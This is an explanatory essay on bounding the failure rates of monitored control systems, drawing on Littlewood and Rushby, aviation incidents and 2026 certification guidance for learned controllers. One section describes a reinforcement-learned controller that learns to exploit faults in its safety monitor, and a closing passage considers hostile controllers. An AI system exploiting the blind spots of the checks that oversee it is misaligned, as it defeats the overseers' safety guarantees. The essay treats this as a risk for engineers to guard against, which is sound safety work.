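*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) develops a way to include a proof in such a calculation. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it is free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

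A proof is evidence that the simple component has no fault that could ever cause a critical failure, but it doesn't guarantee this, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore describe the component by its probability of imperfection, which is an assessor's probability that it has at least one such fault. They consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, formally verified component, but acknowledge that nobody has experience in assigning such numbers.

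Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two components to find how often both fail, because both may fail in the same difficult situations. Suppose 1% of situations are difficult, and each component fails in 10% of those and never otherwise. Each component then fails in one situation in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. But even if their failures within the difficult situations are independent, both fail in 1% × 10% × 10% of all situations, or one in 10,000.

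The probability of imperfection avoids this problem. Let F be the rate at which the main controller violates a safety requirement, and P the monitor's probability of imperfection. In a very short time δt, an undetected failure occurs only if the controller fails and the monitor misses it. A perfect monitor never misses a failure, so

**P(undetected failure in δt) ≤ P(controller fails in δt and monitor is imperfect)**

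**= P(controller fails in δt | monitor is imperfect) × P**

**= F δt × P.**

The inequality in the first line is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every failure. The result is therefore still valid even if difficult situations make the monitor miss more failures. The last step holds because whether the monitor has a fault doesn't vary between situations, so knowing that it has one doesn't change the probability that the controller will fail in the next second.

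In practice, assessors know neither F nor P exactly, and their uncertainty about the two may be linked. Suppose they think the same team built both components and is equally likely to be good or bad. With a good team, F is 10⁻⁵ per hour and P is 10⁻⁴. With a bad team, F is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ per hour and P is 1.9 × 10⁻³. The average of F is 10⁻⁴ per hour and the average of P is 10⁻³. Multiplying these averages gives 10⁻⁷ per hour, but the average of the product FP is 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

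Littlewood and Rushby argue that assessors can often treat their beliefs about a complex controller and a very simple monitor as independent, because the two do such different jobs. The components may still share parts, such as sensors, so a separate term M covers failures from shared causes:

**rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × P**

The bound covers only failures that the monitor misses. After an alarm, a fallback has to keep the aircraft safe, so a safety claim for runtime assurance also needs a figure for how often the fallback fails when it takes over.

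### Why a better proof may hardly help

Suppose the controller fails once in 10,000 hours, so F is 10⁻⁴ per hour. If P is 10⁻³ and M is 10⁻⁶ per hour, undetected failures occur at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, or about once in 900,000 hours. The table shows how the bound changes when one of these values changes.

| Change | M per hour | F × P per hour | Bound per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
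| Proof ten times less trustworthy (P = 10⁻²) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Proof 100 times more trustworthy (P = 10⁻⁵) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Shared causes ten times rarer (M = 10⁻⁷) | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

Making the proof 100 times more trustworthy lowers the bound by only 9%, because shared causes account for most of it. Giving the monitor its own distance sensor could lower the bound far more. Meeting the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ would require making M a thousand times smaller, which no improvement to the proof would do.

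How small M can credibly be is a matter of judgement. Littlewood and Rushby think good design can make it small for a monitored system. However, they also report that British nuclear guidance recommends a limit of 10⁻⁵ per demand for claims about common-cause faults, on the view that assessors always have some remaining doubts. (A demand is an occasion on which a protection system has to act.)

F is easier to support with evidence. If a controller runs for 30,000 hours without failing in tests that represent real use, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 hours. They also need a reliable way to recognise failures during these tests.

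A related result does not assume that beliefs about the two components are independent. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose assessors of a shutdown system are 95% confident that the main component fails on less than one demand in 10,000, and 90% confident that the backup's probability of imperfection is below one in 10,000. They can then be 85% confident that the whole system fails on less than one demand in 100 million, because the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, whether or not they are independent.

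### If the controller was trained against the monitor

Littlewood and Rushby had conventionally engineered controllers in mind. Applying their argument to a controller that learned with its monitor switched on goes beyond their paper.

The last step of the argument assumes that the controller fails equally often whether or not the monitor has a fault. Training with reinforcement learning can make this false by favouring unsafe actions that the monitor lets through by mistake.

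Suppose that behind a perfect monitor the controller would make one unsafe proposal in 10,000 hours, but behind an imperfect one it would learn to exploit the fault and do so once every ten hours. If the probability P that the monitor is imperfect is 10⁻³, the controller's average failure rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, and multiplying by P gives 2 × 10⁻⁷. But the true rate of undetected failures is 10⁻³ × 0.1, or 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 500 times higher.

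Engineers can restore the product by testing the finished controller. If they show that it makes at most one unsafe proposal in 10,000 hours, whether or not the monitor has a fault, undetected failures again occur at a rate of at most 10⁻⁴ × P. But the testers must not use the monitor, or another program with the same rule, to decide which proposals are unsafe. Such a test would miss exactly the unsafe proposals that the monitor wrongly accepts. The engineers also have to repeat the test after every retraining, which removes one of the main advantages of runtime assurance.

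The tests may also show a much larger F than engineers expect. A controller that has always run with a monitor may constantly propose unsafe actions, as some of Hamilton and colleagues' spacecraft agents did. If it makes one unsafe proposal a minute, F is 60 per hour, and with P = 10⁻³ the bound is 0.06 per hour. M can grow too, because small errors in a shared braking figure cause crashes when the controller always drives at the limit of what the monitor allows.

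A weaker claim holds however the controller was trained, because a perfect monitor catches every unsafe action. If the probability that the monitor is imperfect is P = 10⁻³, and we leave shared causes aside, there is at least a 99.9% probability that it never misses a failure, however long the system runs. This is the probabilistic counterpart of a theorem that holds for every controller. The claim is still weak for a fleet, because every vehicle would have the same fault if the monitor were imperfect.

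### False alarms

A monitor also adds a new kind of failure, because it may interrupt a controller that is working properly. Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound for such false alarms:

**rate of false alarms ≤ M₂ + F₂ × P₂**

M₂ is the rate of false alarms from shared causes. P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause a false alarm, and F₂ is the rate at which it raises false alarms if it has one. The controller's reliability doesn't reduce this rate. If a false alarm is dangerous, assessors may need P₂ to be as small as 10⁻⁶. Failure-free tests of the monitor could support an F₂ of about 10⁻³, and then a P₂ of about 10⁻³ might be enough.

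To compare designs, engineers multiply each rate by the severity of its worst result and add the two products. A false alarm does little harm if it only makes pilots work through a checklist, but one that makes a car brake fully on a motorway may cause the vehicle behind to hit it.

Many monitors around learned controllers, such as the braking monitor that subtracts 3 m from every distance reading, raise false alarms by design. For such a monitor P₂ is 1, so a proof can't make the product small, and engineers have to measure how often it intervenes needlessly.

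### Almost perfect monitors

Testing provides weak evidence that a component is perfect. A component that passes a million tests may be perfect, or it may have a fault that causes a failure once in a billion demands. Assessors with only vague prior beliefs can't rule out the second explanation. In the worst case consistent with those beliefs, even infinitely many successful tests don't increase their confidence that the component is perfect.

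*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses a weaker property. A component is "quasi-perfect" if its probability of failure per demand is at most some tiny number ε. In the paper's example, a reactor protection system faces about 100 demands in 50 years. For 99% confidence that it will handle them all, ε has to be about 10⁻⁴.

If p_A is the probability that the main component fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that the other one is not quasi-perfect, the bound for the system is

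**P(system fails on a demand) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A p_B**

The first term accounts for the case where a quasi-perfect component still fails, and the second is the familiar product. When ε = 0, the formula reduces to Littlewood and Rushby's original bound.

Successful tests increase confidence in quasi-perfection. In one example, ε is 10⁻⁶ and the assessors are 95% confident that at least 90% of programs developed in the same way are perfect. Their upper limit for p_B is 10% after one test, 2.5% after 100,000 tests and about one in a million after ten million. If they start from 22% instead of 90%, the limit after 100,000 tests is still 74%. Tests are therefore most useful when assessors already have good reasons, such as a proof, to expect perfection.

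Zhao and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations. They derive the bound for two-component shutdown systems, not for a monitor that supervises a controller continuously. A similar bound for monitors would require defining a demand and finding evidence of how often demands occur. That evidence can be hard to get for a learned controller, because the controller's behaviour determines how often the monitor has to act.

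### Two aircraft whose monitors watched the wrong thing

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its engines lost power. The crew found that the tanks feeding those engines were empty and that the other two engines' tanks were very low, although the aircraft had plenty of fuel elsewhere. They declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

Two computers on the A340 control the movement of fuel between tanks, and the one that appears healthier sends the commands. Both had known faults that day but met the minimum requirements for flight. The one that appeared healthier could not send data, so its correct commands never reached the pumps.

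A separate monitoring device detected that the fuel levels were low, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore this device unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since a working fuel computer can judge the levels more accurately. The investigators recommended that the device always be able to trigger a warning.

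Littlewood and Rushby propose monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. Such a monitor could have raised an alarm early in the flight, and probably would not cause many false alarms. They recommend taking the properties to monitor from the aircraft's safety case. Critical software usually meets its detailed requirements, so monitoring those requirements achieves little when they are wrong.

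The other case is American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled several times in succession on 12 May 1997. While the pilots struggled to regain control, a monitor was checking whether one of the aircraft's data connections was working. It treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and so as faulty data. The stalled aircraft really was rolling faster than that, so the monitor reset the connection, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while.

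The monitor met its specification, so a proof of its correctness would have succeeded and the displays would still have gone blank. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that the designers could have found a much better property with the data available. They conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution and suggest alternatives such as a fault-tolerant data connection.

Littlewood and Rushby treat the choice of property as a matter of reliability rather than including it in the probability of imperfection, because a property can fit the danger well in one situation and badly in another. For example, a roll-rate limit works in normal flight but fails in a stall. Assessors therefore have to estimate how often the property fails.

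Their argument suggests another term for the bound. If q is the share of the controller's failures that the monitored property doesn't capture, the bound becomes

**M + F × (P + q)**

With the earlier numbers and q = 1%, the rate rises from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a perfect proof would lower it only to 2.0 × 10⁻⁶. Engineers must estimate q from the controller's failures rather than from typical situations, because the controller and the property may both do badly in the same unusual conditions.

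### What aviation standards ask for in 2026

Aviation guidelines accepted monitors long before learned controllers. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a system can reach Level A, the level Sha's flight control system had to meet, by combining a main component developed to Level C with a monitor developed to Level A. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying neural-network controllers, and describes the standard F3269 and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for the method.

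F3269 comes from the standards organisation ASTM, which wrote it mainly for drones. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) requires designers to calculate the system's coverage, meaning all conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour and some fallback can keep the aircraft safe. If D_M contains the conditions that the monitors cover and D_F those that the fallbacks cover, the coverage is

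**D = D_M ∩ D_F**

The designer must ensure that the system is used only inside D. Suppose the braking car from earlier has a sensor range of 60 m, and engineers have tested its brakes only on dry roads. At speeds above about 26 m/s (94 km/h), the braking rule requires more than 60 m, so the monitor can't detect a stationary obstacle in time. Under an equivalent standard for cars, D would include only dry roads and speeds up to 26 m/s. Someone would have to keep the car off wet roads or test its brakes on them.

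Other requirements of the standard correspond to other assumptions of the safety proof:

- Designers must measure and allow for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.
- The monitor and the fallback may use only data that has passed checks for validity and consistency.
- Designers must detect and handle failures of the monitor, the switch and the fallback.
- They must develop these components to the assurance level that a safety assessment of the whole aircraft requires.

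The standard also recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and warns against using a monitor to compensate for a badly designed controller. It does not require a formal proof. A proof could help a designer calculate the coverage, but the aviation authority still decides whether to accept the result.

ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. An employee of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) co-wrote a paper with Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the thinking behind the revision. This shows that the regulator took part in the discussion, not that it approved any particular design. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety, which is a plan for developing guidance and not a set of approval criteria, distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that continue to learn in use.

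European guidance is more detailed but unfinished. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed specifications for trustworthy AI that cover supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA intends to add reinforcement learning later. EASA (2026), a draft concept paper published in June, addresses reinforcement learning and aircraft systems that operate without a person present. The consultation closed on 12 August.

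In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. It suggests that authorities ask where this domain ends, what the system should not be used for, and how the operator will detect changes in the data after deployment. These questions concern the assumptions of a safety proof more than its logic.

EASA leaves the choice of methods to developers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 journal paper, fills part of this gap by deriving the limits for a learned component from those of the whole system. The derivation is set out as a series of documents, starting with a description of how people will use the system.

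The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target date. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) did the same later that year.

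The committee's work plan, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, also includes a report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, targeted for June 2027. A developer seeking approval for a reinforcement-learned flight controller therefore can't yet rely on a finished joint standard. Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for a company that sells such systems, argue that guidance from different authorities is converging on independent runtime checks but acknowledge that it isn't a single certification regime.

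### A worked safety case for a neural controller

US military aircraft have to meet airworthiness criteria in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. The US Air Force's 2022 advisory *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* warns that learned functions typically don't meet all of the handbook's expectations for verifying software. Programmes that use them for safety-critical tasks may need special architectures and adapted criteria. The advisory doesn't specify which architectures would be acceptable.

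Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) show in *Bridging the Gap* what such an adaptation could look like. Their design places a barrier-function monitor between a neural controller and a vehicle. They examined two sections of the handbook and found two criteria that a complex neural controller would have difficulty meeting. One requires evaluating whether the software contributes to hazards, and the other requires a plan for verifying every function of the system.

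Without a monitor, the case for safety rests on verified properties of the controller and the vehicle. Adding a monitor reduces what engineers have to verify about both, but they also have to verify the monitor. Rowanhill and colleagues set out the new argument as a tree. The top claim is that the combined system produces safe commands even if the neural network doesn't. Each claim below it rests on further claims or on evidence.

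The definition of a safe command includes the condition that the vehicle carries the command out correctly. The argument therefore needs evidence about the vehicle as well as a proof about the monitor. The table shows some of the evidence needed.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The safety rule is the right one | Written specification, peer review, approval by an authority |
| The model of the vehicle's motion is good enough | Analysis and review, more detailed simulation, checks on that simulation |
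| The limits on wind and other disturbances are right | Table of limits, review of standards and literature, expert review |
| The barrier functions follow from the rule and the model | Mathematical derivation, peer and expert review |
| The monitor works in unusual conditions | Model analysis, expert review of the conditions, plots of the vehicle's response |

Only the fourth row is mainly about mathematics. The first row addresses the error in Flight 903, where the rule itself, a roll-rate limit, was wrong. A reviewer who had never considered a stalled aircraft might also have approved that limit.

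Rowanhill and colleagues count 51 pieces of evidence, although the categories they list add up to 55. Eleven are proofs, equations or other mathematical analyses. The rest include simulations, expert reviews, timing analyses and checks on the tools.

The argument meets the hazard criterion only for dangers that the monitor's safety rules prevent. A monitor that prevents collisions, for example, provides no evidence that the controller won't let the fuel run out. Rowanhill and colleagues worked with an abstract design, not a particular aircraft, and did not have time to analyse other relevant sections of the handbook, including those on systems and control behaviour. They add that experts and regulators must always judge the quality of such an argument. Their paper proposes in detail how to seek approval, but does not report an authority granting it.

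### How security certificates handle assumptions

Computer security has a longer tradition of certificates that list their assumptions. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, a vendor describes the threats its product should resist and the assumptions made about the product's surroundings. Typical assumptions are that administrators are trustworthy and that the server is in a locked room. Evaluators accept these assumptions without testing them. At the highest of the standard's seven assurance levels, the vendor must also formally verify the design.

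A customer may learn little about their own situation from an accurate certificate. In 2002, Windows 2000 received a certificate at the fourth level. The certificate was based on a security profile from the US National Security Agency that assumed cooperative users and required any connected computers to be under the same management. Most office computers connected to the internet did not meet that condition, so the certificate did not establish that they were safe from strangers online.

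Under the Common Criteria, customers must check that their environment matches the listed assumptions. ASTM's standard is more demanding because it makes the designer responsible for keeping the aircraft within its coverage. The difference makes sense because an administrator can inspect a server room before installing a product, whereas an aircraft can fly out of its tested conditions within minutes. A certificate for a monitor in a vehicle would therefore need to specify who checks each assumption during operation and what happens when one fails.

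A vendor could also seek a security certificate for the monitor alone. The learned controller would count as part of the monitor's environment, and the vendor could list "the controller is not hostile" among the assumptions. The certificate would be valid, but it would no longer cover hostile controllers. Buyers should check that the controller is listed as a threat instead.
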